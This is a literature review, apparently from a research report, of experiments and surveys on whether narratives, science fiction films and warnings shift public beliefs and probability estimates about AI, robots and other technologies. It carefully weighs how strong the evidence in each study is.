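Stories change people's beliefs more than hearing nothing about the subject does. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined 37 studies of beliefs, with 7,376 participants in total, and found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and agreement with it. This corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations if the groups in each study were of equal size. Rahmani and colleagues, who covered only films, television and audio drama, found a similar difference of 0.32 when the comparison group received an unrelated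 message or none.

Stories are little better than factual messages at changing beliefs, and may be worse. Rahmani and colleagues put the difference at 0.01 standard deviations when the factual message contained equivalent information. In *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude, and intention*, Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues (2014) compared stories with statistics in health campaigns. Statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions.

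| Meta-analysis | What researchers compared stories with | Effect of stories on beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard | Control conditions | Correlation of 0.17 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | No message or an unrelated one | 0.32 standard deviations higher |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Non-narrative message with equivalent content | 0.01 higher, not distinguishable from zero |
| Oschatz and Marker | Non-narrative message, tested immediately | 0.02 higher, not distinguishable from zero |
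| Oschatz and Marker | Non-narrative message, tested later | 0.11 higher, not distinguishable from zero |
| Zebregs and colleagues | Statistics | Weaker than statistics |

An average effect of 0.32 means that a randomly chosen person who saw a film will agree with its message more than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the film had no effect. This assumes that beliefs in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. The effect is real, but the two groups' beliefs still overlap a great deal.

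The effect may be even smaller outside the laboratory. Across all outcomes, including attitudes and behavior, Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 in laboratory experiments and 0.11 in field experiments, where people watched or listened in more natural surroundings. An effect of 0.11 would raise the starting figure of 50% to only about 53%, rather than 59%, and the field result was not clearly different from zero.

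It is less clear whether fictional stories have weaker effects than true ones. Braddock and Dillard obtained mixed results when they compared the two. Oschatz and Marker later found that true stories outperformed non-narrative messages by 0.11 standard deviations and invented stories did so by 0.08, but only four of the 14 studies had used true stories. Rahmani and colleagues instead compared films and programs made mainly to entertain with those made to educate or persuade. The average effects were nearly identical, at 0.24 and 0.23, although researchers had usually tested the two kinds in different settings and on different topics.

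These results weaken the idea that stories have a special power to bypass judgment. If people respond to information about technology as they do to health messages, a report on laboratory accidents would change their probability estimates at least as much as a film about such an accident. But far more people watch films than read accident reports, and Rahmani and colleagues suggest that entertainment's main advantage may be that it attracts large and varied audiences. *Jurassic Park* could therefore have influenced public opinion of genetic engineering more than any risk assessment, even if it changed each viewer's beliefs no more than reading an assessment would have.

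We can't convert these averages into percentage points of probability. All but two of Oschatz and Marker's studies concerned health, and most of the studies that Rahmani and colleagues used to compare receiving a story with receiving no message dealt with health or prejudice. A film that corrects a mistaken belief about HIV gives viewers information about a disease that already exists. We can't infer from an effect of 0.32 standard deviations on such a belief whether a thriller would raise someone's estimate of the probability of a future pandemic from 10% to 11% or to 20%.

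### Dystopian fiction and political attitudes

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on dystopian stories such as *The Hunger Games*, in which a dictatorship forces children to fight to the death on television. The stories made participants more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence.

Jones and Paris also tested the common belief that such stories make audiences cynical and passive. They found no evidence that participants lost trust in politics or confidence in their own ability to influence it. If participants had taken the fictional dictatorships as evidence about their own government, their trust might well have fallen. The stories seem instead to have affected what they thought people are justified in doing when a government is unjust. A viewer can believe that violence against a tyrant is justified and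 still think her own country is very unlikely to have one.

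## Experiments with stories and warnings about AI and robots

Some of the most direct tests of whether science fiction affects opinion are about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Opponents call them "killer robots", and some commentators think the public dislikes them because of Hollywood. Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, quotes the writer Joshua Foust, who blamed the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* and *Battlestar Galactica* for teaching Americans that machines acting without human input will destroy humanity.

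### The words "killer robots" and a list of films

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this idea in a survey experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They published the study in 2018 and summarized it in Good Authority. The survey took place in 2013, according to Pintér (2026), *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on fictional AI and robots.

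Some respondents read questions about "autonomous weapons" and others about "killer robots". The researchers also gave everyone a list of popular films and television series, several featuring killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half saw the list before the weapons questions, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half saw it afterward. Neither the choice of label nor the timing of the list changed opposition to the weapons in the sample as a whole.

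In an early analysis for Duck of Minerva, Carpenter reported that nearly 40% of respondents strongly opposed autonomous weapons, and that the wording made almost no difference. A majority supported a campaign for a ban whether or not its name included "killer robots". But with 500 people in each group, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about six percentage points, so the survey could have missed a small effect.

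A reader of Carpenter's analysis had the opposite worry to Foust's, that the label might trivialize the weapons by making them sound like something from a comic book. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both possibilities, and that the label had little effect either way.

The list did seem to affect people who had watched a lot of science fiction. They were more likely than others to oppose the weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had seen the list first. If films led their fans to dismiss armed robots as fiction, seeing the list should have weakened their opposition. But this result comes from only part of the sample, and researchers who compare several subgroups will sometimes find a difference by chance.

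Young and Carpenter conclude that most Americans who oppose autonomous weapons are reacting to the weapons themselves. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and many gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons. The researchers think that occasional exposure to killer-robot images has little influence, and that fiction affects opinion only among people immersed in it. Respondents' explanations are weak evidence for this, because people often don't know where their beliefs came from. In the experiments on planted facts, readers believed they had long known things they had just read in a story.

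A list of titles is also a weak treatment, because it only reminds people of films, and both groups had grown up with the same ones. If decades of *Terminator* had already made everyone more afraid of armed robots, the experiment would find no difference between the groups. It can therefore measure the effect of a reminder, but not the effect of long familiarity with the stories. Young and Carpenter also measured opposition to autonomous weapons, not judgments of probability. A person might oppose them because she thinks a machine should never decide to kill, even if she considers a malfunction very unlikely.

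People can change their opinions about autonomous weapons when they are given a reason to, which the label "killer robot" does not provide. In Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported that public support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary.

Wording had similarly little effect in a study of AI more generally. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the systems that recommend films and products. Some versions described AI in human terms, such as how models "think", while others used more technical phrases. The researchers compared 13 measures of opinion, including fear of losing control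 of AI. The evidence favored little or no difference between the versions on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

### Pictures of film villains

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) used pictures, which remind people of a film more directly than its title does. They surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. Some people also saw pictures of a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, a murderous AI from the *Avengers* films. Others saw pictures of Amazon's and Apple's virtual assistants, pictures of real personal robots, or no pictures.

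The researchers separately varied a short text. One version suggested that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, and another that it could disrupt lives and end humanity. Some participants read both and some read neither. Everyone then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI, and the researchers combined the answers into a measure of support from 0 to 4.

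The pictures had no clear effect on their own. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains with the warning and highest (2.70) among those who saw the virtual assistants with the hopeful text. These two groups read different texts, so the pictures alone can't explain the gap. Bingaman and colleagues think a picture may reinforce a text that carries the same message. The combination of text and picture explained only about 1% of the variation in support.

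Pintér concludes from the experiment that science fiction films could fundamentally influence public acceptance of AI, but the results don't support so strong a conclusion. The experiment is relevant to the newspapers that illustrated a story about AI risk with red-eyed robot heads. People who saw the villains with the warning supported AI less than people who read the warning alone, although that particular difference may be due to chance. If such pictures made a warning look silly, the people who saw them should have supported AI more.

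### A film about a helpful robot

Few researchers have shown people an entire film about a robot. Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, had 29 students watch *Robot and Frank*, in which an aging jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. Another 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which is about a time machine inventor and has nothing to do with robots. The students then rated, from 1 to 5, how clear an idea they had of robots that care for the elderly, how well such robots fitted their own principles, and how willing they would be to use one. They answered the same questions online about two weeks later.

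Students who had seen the robot film felt they had a clearer idea of such robots, by 1.00 points immediately afterward and 0.97 points two weeks later. But they were not clearly more willing to use one. Their willingness was 0.16 points higher at first and 0.12 points higher later, differences that could easily arise by chance. The sample was small, so the true immediate effect could be anything from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.7.

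The researchers nevertheless report an indirect link between the film and willingness. They estimated it with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into steps. The film raised clarity by 1.00 points. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more personal connection to the robots, and each point of connection went with 0.79 points more willingness. Multiplying the steps gives

1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30

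The same calculation after two weeks gives 0.32, and both results were statistically significant. The film's total effect was only 0.16 at first, so other effects of the film must have partly cancelled this one. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a technology might also put some people off it.

Only the first step in the calculation is experimental, because the researchers assigned the films at random but couldn't assign clarity or personal connection. A student who already liked the idea of robot care might say both that it suited her principles and that she would use it, so the last step could mostly reflect two ways of asking about the same attitude. The experiment gives good evidence that the film made students feel better informed, but much weaker evidence that feeling better informed made them more willing to use a robot.

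The increase in clarity still matters for the inflation hypothesis, because events that are easier to imagine often seem more likely. But the researchers didn't ask students how likely it was that people would use care robots. Their questionnaire told students that such robots would be in wide use within a few years. The researchers also didn't test whether the students' clearer idea was accurate.

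*Robot and Frank* is also far more reassuring than *Terminator*, and Appel and colleagues accept that a film about dangerous technology might have had a more negative effect. Fiction can evidently also make a robot less frightening. They describe an earlier experiment in which people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a factual leaflet about it.

### One victim or many

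Another team tested whether stories about AI harms cause more concern when they focus on one person. It asked 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia to read a short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or an AI-designed chemical weapon. Each story had one version that followed an individual victim and another that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading. Every story increased concern, but the versions with an individual victim increased it more.

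Participants also rated those versions as more vivid, and in a mediation analysis, vividness accounted for the additional concern. This fits the availability heuristic, but the analysis has the same weakness as the one for *Robot and Frank*. The researchers chose which version each person read but did not vary vividness separately. A reader might have become worried because she sympathized with the victim, then rated the story as vivid because it had worried her. Someone asked whether the team had used causal mediation analysis, which makes assumptions about such alternatives explicit. A researcher replied that the data were public but did not say which method they had used.

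All but one of the stories came from news reports. The exception described an event that hasn't happened, involving an AI-designed nerve agent, and its version with an individual victim was the most compelling of all the stories. An invented event can therefore be as compelling as real ones, although this story may also have been compelling because a nerve agent is deadlier than a deepfake.

The experiment would have been a good test of inflation if the researchers had asked about probability. One victim's experience shows that a harm can happen but is little evidence of how often it does. If readers of the victim's story had given higher probabilities than readers of the statistics, vividness would probably have pushed their estimates beyond the evidence. A difference in concern is harder to interpret, because it is reasonable to care more about a person after learning her story.

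### Headlines, slogans and articles

Non-fiction warnings are a useful comparison because they show how much a serious text about AI can change people's views. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report the size of this effect in the three University of Zurich experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of The New York Times. Participants in the treatment groups each read five headlines on a single theme, and a control group read none.

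The five headlines about threats to humanity slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

These ratings mix judgments about probability with judgments about what AI could do. Hoes and Gilardi had asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and someone could think AI capable of a catastrophe that will probably never happen. They recognized this problem, so in the later experiments they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years. They report that the catastrophe headlines had no consistent effect on how likely people thought present harms were, but they give no estimate of the effect on how likely people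 thought catastrophe was.

The experiments also tested whether fear of extinction distracts people from problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses, as the idea of a finite pool of worry suggests. The researchers found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, people who read about threats to humanity rated the impact of present harms somewhat lower, but the third did not reproduce the result.

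Hoes called the existential threats "sci-fi doom" when she announced the findings. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* criticizes that description as totally inappropriate. The participants had read something closer to newspaper headlines than to science fiction.

A warning can raise people's estimate of a danger without persuading them to do anything about it. The message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* measured only persuasion. In October 2025, participants saw 15 sets of four messages about AI, drawn from a pool of 18, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Of the six themes, extinction scored lowest overall but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

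This method ranks messages against each other, so one theme must come last even if all six are persuasive. The researchers think films are part of the problem, because killer robots and heroic rescues make an AI takeover seem to belong with superhero villains. This explanation is the deflation hypothesis, but their test did not vary whether a message resembled a film.

The message test also suggests that a story is not always more persuasive than a plain statement. One mental health message was a one-sentence story told by someone whose AI therapist had left them unsure what was real. It did so badly that it pulled down the average for its whole theme. A story that short may not have the effect of a longer one about a victim.

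Longer warnings can have clearer effects. Hou and colleagues had 97 people in a "Doomsday" condition read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic AI risks. One passage compared AI's possible power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, participants took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The results for beliefs about whether humans might lose control of AI, the fear closest to *Terminator*, were inconclusive.

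The evidence about views of AI's effect on society is stronger than the evidence about safety testing, because participants answered the same question about society before and after reading. The researchers asked different questions about safety testing each time, which could explain part of the apparent change. Still, the articles clearly changed some opinions within one session, whereas describing AI in human terms had little effect. Together with the "killer robots" experiment, this suggests that a text's claims about a technology matter more than the words it uses to describe it. Films also make claims about how a technology behaves, so the weak effects of labels don't show that films have weak effects.

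### Newcomers and experts

People who already know the arguments about AI risk may respond less to hearing them again. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* provides some evidence for this from a Harvard event. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction, then discussed objections with a Harvard physicist and took questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

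The rise in the median from 50% to 70% overstates the change. Participants chose one of seven probability ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 participants did not change their answer. The changes varied with how much people had heard about the subject before.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Mean change in percentage points |
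|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Someone who hears a good argument for the first time should change her probability estimate more than someone who has already taken it into account, so the newcomers' larger shift doesn't show that they were simply easier to sway.

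Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so the fall in their average means little. Soares also helped write the report, and no comparison audience heard a different talk. Some people may have raised their estimates because they thought the speaker wanted them to, although they answered anonymously. Attendees also described their earlier familiarity only after the event, when persuaded listeners might have decided that they had known less than they thought.

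AI specialists showed similarly little change in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. The survey gave 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students one of four readings. Three were warnings about technology, including a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Before and after reading, respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as that people overstate catastrophic risks. Their answers moved slightly toward concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per reading, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect.

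Some respondents did associate warnings with fiction. One complained that the reading offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another said the biggest misconception about AI risk was that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humanity, as in many films. The deflation hypothesis predicts such reactions, but the respondents may have had other reasons for doubting the risk, so neither comment shows that a film lowered anyone's estimate.

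Knowing the arguments and knowing the films may have opposite effects on how people respond. In the Harvard study, people who knew the arguments best changed their estimates least, while in Young and Carpenter's survey, people who had seen the most science fiction reacted most to a reminder of it. This is only a possibility, because the two studies measured different things. Researchers could test it by recording both kinds of knowledge before showing people a film.

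### Studies that combined fiction with probability

In a search for studies that used fiction and measured probability, the closest match was one by Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini (2024), which Pintér describes. In it, 128 engineering students answered questions about the future after watching science fiction films and reading an article about human-robot interaction. Of these students, 77.3% thought mechanization would fundamentally transform the world by 2030, and nearly half considered a technological takeover realistic.

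Pintér points out that the study does not show what the students believed beforehand. Without that information or a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the films raised their expectations, lowered them or did not change them. Calling a takeover "realistic" is also as vague as calling a risk "moderate". The search found no controlled experiment that showed people fiction about AI and then asked for the probability of a catastrophe.

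| Study | Treatment | Did it use fiction? | Outcome | Did it measure probability? | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and Carpenter | "Killer robots" label | Label only | Opposition to autonomous weapons | No | No clear change |
| Young and Carpenter | List of films before the questions | Titles only | Opposition to autonomous weapons | No | No overall change; higher among heavy viewers |
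| Bingaman and colleagues | Pictures of film villains | Pictures only | Support for AI | No | No clear change alone; lowest support with a warning |
| Appel and colleagues | Film about a helpful robot | Yes | Clarity and willingness to use robots | No | Clarity higher; no clear overall change in willingness |
| Experiment with 1,794 readers | Stories with one victim or statistics | One invented event; the rest from news | Concern about AI risks | No | Higher, especially with one victim |
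| Kumar and Rukmini | Films and an article | Yes | Expectations about the future | Only roughly | Unknown |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines about catastrophe | No | AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Partly | Slightly higher |
| *From Catastrophic to Concrete* | Short messages on six themes | No | Which messages people found compelling | No | Extinction lowest overall |
| Hou and colleagues | "Doomsday" articles | No | Views of AI's social effect and safety testing | No | More negative |
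| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | Four readings for AI specialists | No | Agreement with statements about AI | No | No clear change |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Talk and discussion | No | Probability of extinction or severe disempowerment | Yes | Higher overall; no self-described expert moved up |

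## Surveys and interviews on science fiction and expected futures

Experiments last minutes or hours, but most people have picked up stories about robots and AI over many years. To study this longer influence, researchers have interviewed people about the future and compared those who watch a lot of science fiction with those who watch little. Both methods give some idea of how people use films when they think about a technology, but neither can show what someone would believe if they had never heard of *Terminator*.

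### What students in Budapest imagined and what they expected

A person can picture an event in detail without thinking it likely. For *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, 30 of them in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 30 in 2024 and 2025. None was studying a scientific or technical subject, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to describe a very good and a very bad future with AI and robots, however unlikely. In another part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen.

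More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about than the good one. For the bad future, students described wars between people and robots, machine dictatorships and people with nothing useful left to do. About a third gave a film title instead of a description, including one who answered, "Like the Matrix!" Good futures were vaguer and closer to the present. Students hoped for better healthcare, or for robots that would cook and wash the dishes, and they could think of very few hopeful films. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap".

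Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction unprompted. Eight said it had not influenced them, though seven of those eight had mentioned it. They may still be right, because a person can cite a film as an example without having been influenced by it. Asking someone to invent a terrible future also makes film references more likely, because it is close to asking for a story.

People mention films much less often when asked a neutral question. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Only 11% mentioned science fiction, and 35 people (about 2%) named *Terminator* or Skynet. Almost half gave general answers such as "robots" or "computers", some of which may also have come from films. Yudkowsky heard about *Terminator*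 far more often, but he had just brought up the dangers of AI.

Most of the Budapest students did not expect the film scenarios to happen. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, two called it highly realistic, and the typical student thought films greatly exaggerate a real problem. Students generally thought the worst futures were improbable and placed them 100 to 200 years away. They found modest improvements, such as robots that help around the house, more achievable.

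This counts against the simplest version of the inflation hypothesis. If people judged likelihood only by how easily they could picture an event, the students should have expected the robot war more than the robot that washes dishes. One student said *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* came to mind immediately, but on reflection she didn't think the future would be like that. She may still have corrected too little, but the published results include no numerical probabilities, so the size of her correction is unknown.

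Placing a danger in the distant future can also hide a very low estimate for the near future. Suppose a student thinks there is a 50% chance that robots will eventually take over, but is sure it won't happen for at least 100 years. She therefore gives it no chance of happening in the next 20 years. Researchers would count her as alarmed if they asked whether it will ever happen, but as unconcerned if they asked only about the next 20 years. Confidence about timing can also be misplaced. Students in the first round often assumed that AI would not produce real art in the foreseeable future, but by the second round this assumption had largely disappeared.

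A few students became more favorable to AI because they found the films too negative. If they also lowered their estimates of AI's dangers, that would be deflation. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble film plots. They inferred this from the interviews and did not measure it.

Students in the second round relied less on films and more on their own experience with tools such as ChatGPT. Some thought a fluent chatbot made the films more believable, while others thought using one showed how much the films exaggerated. Pintér, who also worked on the Budapest study, describes a similar change in his Hungarian review. In a 2013 study by Bruckenberger and colleagues, people adjusted their earlier hopes and fears after meeting a real robot. Both studies suggest that fiction matters most when people have no direct experience. However,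 Vicsek and Pintér interviewed different students in each round, and news coverage of AI had changed between rounds.

### Films as shorthand

Earlier British research also found that people rarely treat frightening films as forecasts. *Science fiction fears?* (Hughes and Kitzinger, 2008) analyzed 20 focus groups with 133 participants in England and Wales. The groups discussed genetically modified crops, stem cell research and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). Together, participants named more than 40 books and films.

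Participants mostly used story titles as shorthand. Someone who mentioned Frankenstein might mean that scientists were arrogant or were interfering with nature, without expecting anyone to build a monster. When participants argued that a frightening story could come true, they cited real events, such as the birth defects caused by the drug thalidomide, the use of nuclear weapons and the spread of mad cow disease. This bears on Yudkowsky's claim that people treat films as historical cases, because these participants knew some actual history and used it as their evidence.

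Participants' fears did not match how much fiction they knew about each technology. They associated nanotechnology with fiction more than the other two technologies, and some could recall no other source of information about it, but it worried them least. GM crops worried them most, although they struggled to name any stories about them. In three groups, someone mentioned Jack and the Beanstalk. Their objections to GM crops concerned companies such as Monsanto, past food scandals and the lack of public consultation. The study compared only three technologies, all of which had received different news coverage, so it can't rule out an effect of fiction. A famous film about GM crops might have made people even more worried. But people can clearly come to fear a technology without knowing much fiction about it.

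Participants took hopeful stories more seriously than frightening ones. They laughed at killer nanobots and walking plants, but several treated the gadgets in *Star Trek* as a guide to the future. They reasoned that flip phones had come true, and one man predicted that whatever films show now, "we'll be using in 20 years time". He was using fiction as a forecast, so these groups did not use it only as shorthand. His reasoning was weak, because people remember the fictional inventions that became real and forget the others. In these groups, fiction may have inflated estimates of a technology's benefits more than of its dangers.

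People also used fiction to mock fears. One participant said the term "Frankenfoods" always made her laugh, and described the scare over GM crops as a story about monster carrots chasing people down the street. The deflation hypothesis predicts this reaction, but she may have decided the fears were groundless before she made the joke.

Only one of the 20 groups clearly confused fact with fiction. Its members had never heard of stem cell research and weren't sure whether a film about a cloned boy was a true story. They assumed a human clone would be the same age as the original and think the same thoughts. After the facilitator explained the science, they decided films had misled them. Like readers who repeat false facts from stories, they had little knowledge they could use to correct what they had seen.

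Kitzinger later argued, in work that Pintér summarizes, that science fiction is an "alibi" that lets scientists avoid answering the public's fears by blaming films for them. The focus groups support her on GM crops, where participants had other reasons for concern. But people can have good reasons for a fear and still be more afraid than those reasons justify, so science fiction could still inflate their fears.

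Studies differ in how many people say fiction influences them. Most of the British participants said it didn't, though they thought it might influence children or less mature viewers. They may not have wanted to seem gullible in a group discussion. In Budapest, 52 of the 60 students acknowledged some influence. In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023), 113 of 121 respondents also said science fiction had affected their views of AI at least slightly. The researchers had recruited partly through online forums about science fiction and AI, and 41 of the respondents had doctorates. Readers in the experiments on planted facts were poor at tracing where their beliefs came from, so both denials and admissions of influence are weak evidence.

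The British and Hungarian studies both found that most people know films exaggerate. They differ on how much films still influence people who know this. Hughes and Kitzinger treat fiction as one resource among many, whereas Vicsek and Pinter think it limits which futures people can describe. Vicsek and Pinter have better evidence about AI, because they asked every student for both a good and a bad future. But the gap they found between the two may not come from films. People might find disasters easier to describe whatever they had watched, because a war has a plot, unlike contentment.

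The British groups also show that films can help people describe good futures. One young woman cited *I, Robot*, in which robots turn on people, for its self-parking cars, and several other teenagers in her group liked the idea. Some of the Americans who answered Brewer and colleagues' question named the same film, and the researchers listed it among portrayals of menacing AI, but a title alone doesn't show what a person took from the story.

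### Cultivation theory

Interviews with a few dozen people can't establish whether heavy viewers of science fiction generally hold different beliefs from everyone else. Cultivation theory, which the communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues developed from the 1970s, holds that television slowly shapes viewers' picture of the world, through patterns that recur across many programs more than through any single one. According to the theory, the more people watch, the closer their beliefs come to what they see on the screen. To test this, researchers count how often programs show something, such as dangerous science. They then ask people about the real world and check whether heavy viewers' answers are closer to the television version than light viewers' answers.

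Gerbner's group studied television as a whole, but later researchers applied the theory to particular genres. Its predictions for science fiction are unclear because the genre contains both threats and promises. *Fictional scenarios, real concerns*, by Eichmeier, Bao and colleagues, cites a study of more than 200 films in which 60% showed science as dangerous, and a study of television in which 80% of scientists were good characters and only 3% were bad. Heavy viewers might therefore become more afraid of science, more hopeful about it, or both. Since almost any result would fit the theory, surveys of science fiction viewers are a weak test of it.

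Cultivation theory also predicts "mainstreaming", in which heavy viewers from different social groups become more alike. Conservatives in the United States tend to be warier of new technologies than liberals. If both groups watch the same programs for years, their opinions should move closer together.

### What surveys of viewers have found

Eichmeier and colleagues came closest to measuring probability. They used a survey of 1,600 American adults about human gene editing, conducted in late 2016 and early 2017. Respondents rated how likely gene editing was to cause harms, such as unintended health problems and discrimination, and to bring benefits, such as curing diseases, on a scale from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). They also reported how much attention they paid to science fiction films and television. Those who paid more attention rated both the harms and the benefits as more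 likely.

This is what the inflation hypothesis would predict if stories make both good and bad outcomes easier to imagine. But science fiction fans may instead just think that people are more likely to use the technology. Suppose one person thinks there is a 40% chance that gene editing will become common and another thinks there is an 80% chance. Both believe that, if it does, there is a 50% chance that it will lead to discrimination. The first should put the chance of discrimination from gene editing at 20% and the second at 40%, although they agree about how dangerous the technology is. Their estimates of its benefits would differ in the same way.

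Eichmeier and colleagues also measured concern by asking, for example, whether gene editing "messes with nature". Attention to science fiction made no clear difference overall. However, paying more attention to it was associated with more concern among liberals and less among conservatives, so the two groups were closer together among people who paid more attention. This fits mainstreaming, but the researchers found no such convergence between more and less religious people, or between people who deferred more and less to scientists.

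*Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, a study in the journal JCOM, surveyed 1,015 American adults in February 2024 about copying human minds into computers and about terraforming, which means making other planets habitable. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more supportive of both and thought terraforming slightly more likely to happen. On a scale from 0 to 3, people who watched nearly every day rated its likelihood about 0.24 points higher than people who rarely watched. The difference between people who followed science news most and least closely was larger, at about 0.87 points.

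Surveys on science fiction viewing and attitudes toward AI have produced different results. Pintér describes one by Liang and Lee, who asked 1,541 Americans in 2015 how often they watched science fiction and how much they feared autonomous robots and AI. More frequent viewers were more fearful, and the association was moderately strong. Brewer and colleagues measured support for AI and found no clear overall relationship with viewing. These results are compatible, because a person can fear AI and still want governments to fund research on it.

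Results for biotechnology are also mixed. Nisbet and Goidel (2007) found that science fiction viewers were more supportive of therapeutic cloning, the use of cloned embryos to produce stem cells for medical treatment. Dawson and colleagues (2022) found no clear link between watching science fiction and support for gene editing.

| Survey | Respondents | Technology | Association with more science fiction |
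|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Lee, in Pintér | 1,541 | Robots and AI | More fear |
| Brewer and colleagues | 1,936 | AI | No clear difference in support |
| Eichmeier and colleagues | 1,600 | Human gene editing | Higher likelihood ratings for both risks and benefits |
| JCOM | 1,015 | Mind uploading | More support; no clear overall difference in likelihood |
| JCOM | 1,015 | Terraforming | More support; slightly higher likelihood |

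### Why these correlations do not show cause

People choose what they watch. Someone excited about technology may seek out science fiction, and someone who fears machines may enjoy having the fear confirmed. Viewers also differ from non-viewers in age, knowledge and interests, any of which could affect their opinions.

These differences can produce a large gap even if films have no effect. Imagine 1,000 people, half of them technology enthusiasts. Sixty percent of the enthusiasts watch science fiction, compared with 20% of the others. Whether or not they watch it, 80% of the enthusiasts and 50% of the others support AI.

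| Group | Enthusiasts | Others | Supporters of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 300 | 100 | 290 of 400 (72.5%) |
| Non-viewers | 200 | 400 | 360 of 600 (60%) |

Viewers are 12.5 percentage points more likely to support AI, although no film has changed anyone's mind. The University of Delaware reported a gap of almost this size, apparently from the first round of Brewer and colleagues' survey: 67% of people who often watched science fiction wanted to do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch it. When Brewer and colleagues used a broader measure of support and accounted for education, income, interest in technology news and other factors, the relationship between viewing and support was too weak to distinguish from zero.

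Statistical adjustment can also remove some of fiction's real effect. If *Star Trek* inspires a teenager to follow technology news, and the news makes her more favorable to AI, then the series has influenced her indirectly. A researcher who compares only people who follow the news equally closely will miss that influence.

Following the same people over time helps to show whether viewing or support came first. Brewer and colleagues questioned 1,205 of their respondents again about six months later and compared people who had started with the same level of support. On a scale from 0 to 4, those who watched science fiction nearly every day ended up about 0.06 points more supportive than those who rarely watched it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The corresponding difference for technology news was about 0.30 points. However, six months is a short time for adults who have been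 watching films for decades, and most of any influence may have come earlier.

The average may also hide opposite effects. Among respondents who regularly followed technology news, the model predicted a later support score of 2.89 for frequent science fiction viewers and 2.30 for non-viewers. But among frequent viewers, it predicted a score of only 1.77 for those who often talked about technology, compared with 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news made frightening portrayals seem exaggerated, while conversations focused on the most menacing ones. Including these combinations in the model explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in support.

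Most of these surveys also treat science fiction as a single category. A person who watches only *Star Trek* and a person who watches only *Terminator* can give the same answer about how often they watch science fiction. Pintér notes that in Young and Carpenter's survey, viewers of frightening series were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons than viewers of hopeful ones. Viewers also choose which of these series to watch, so the difference could reflect attitudes they already held.

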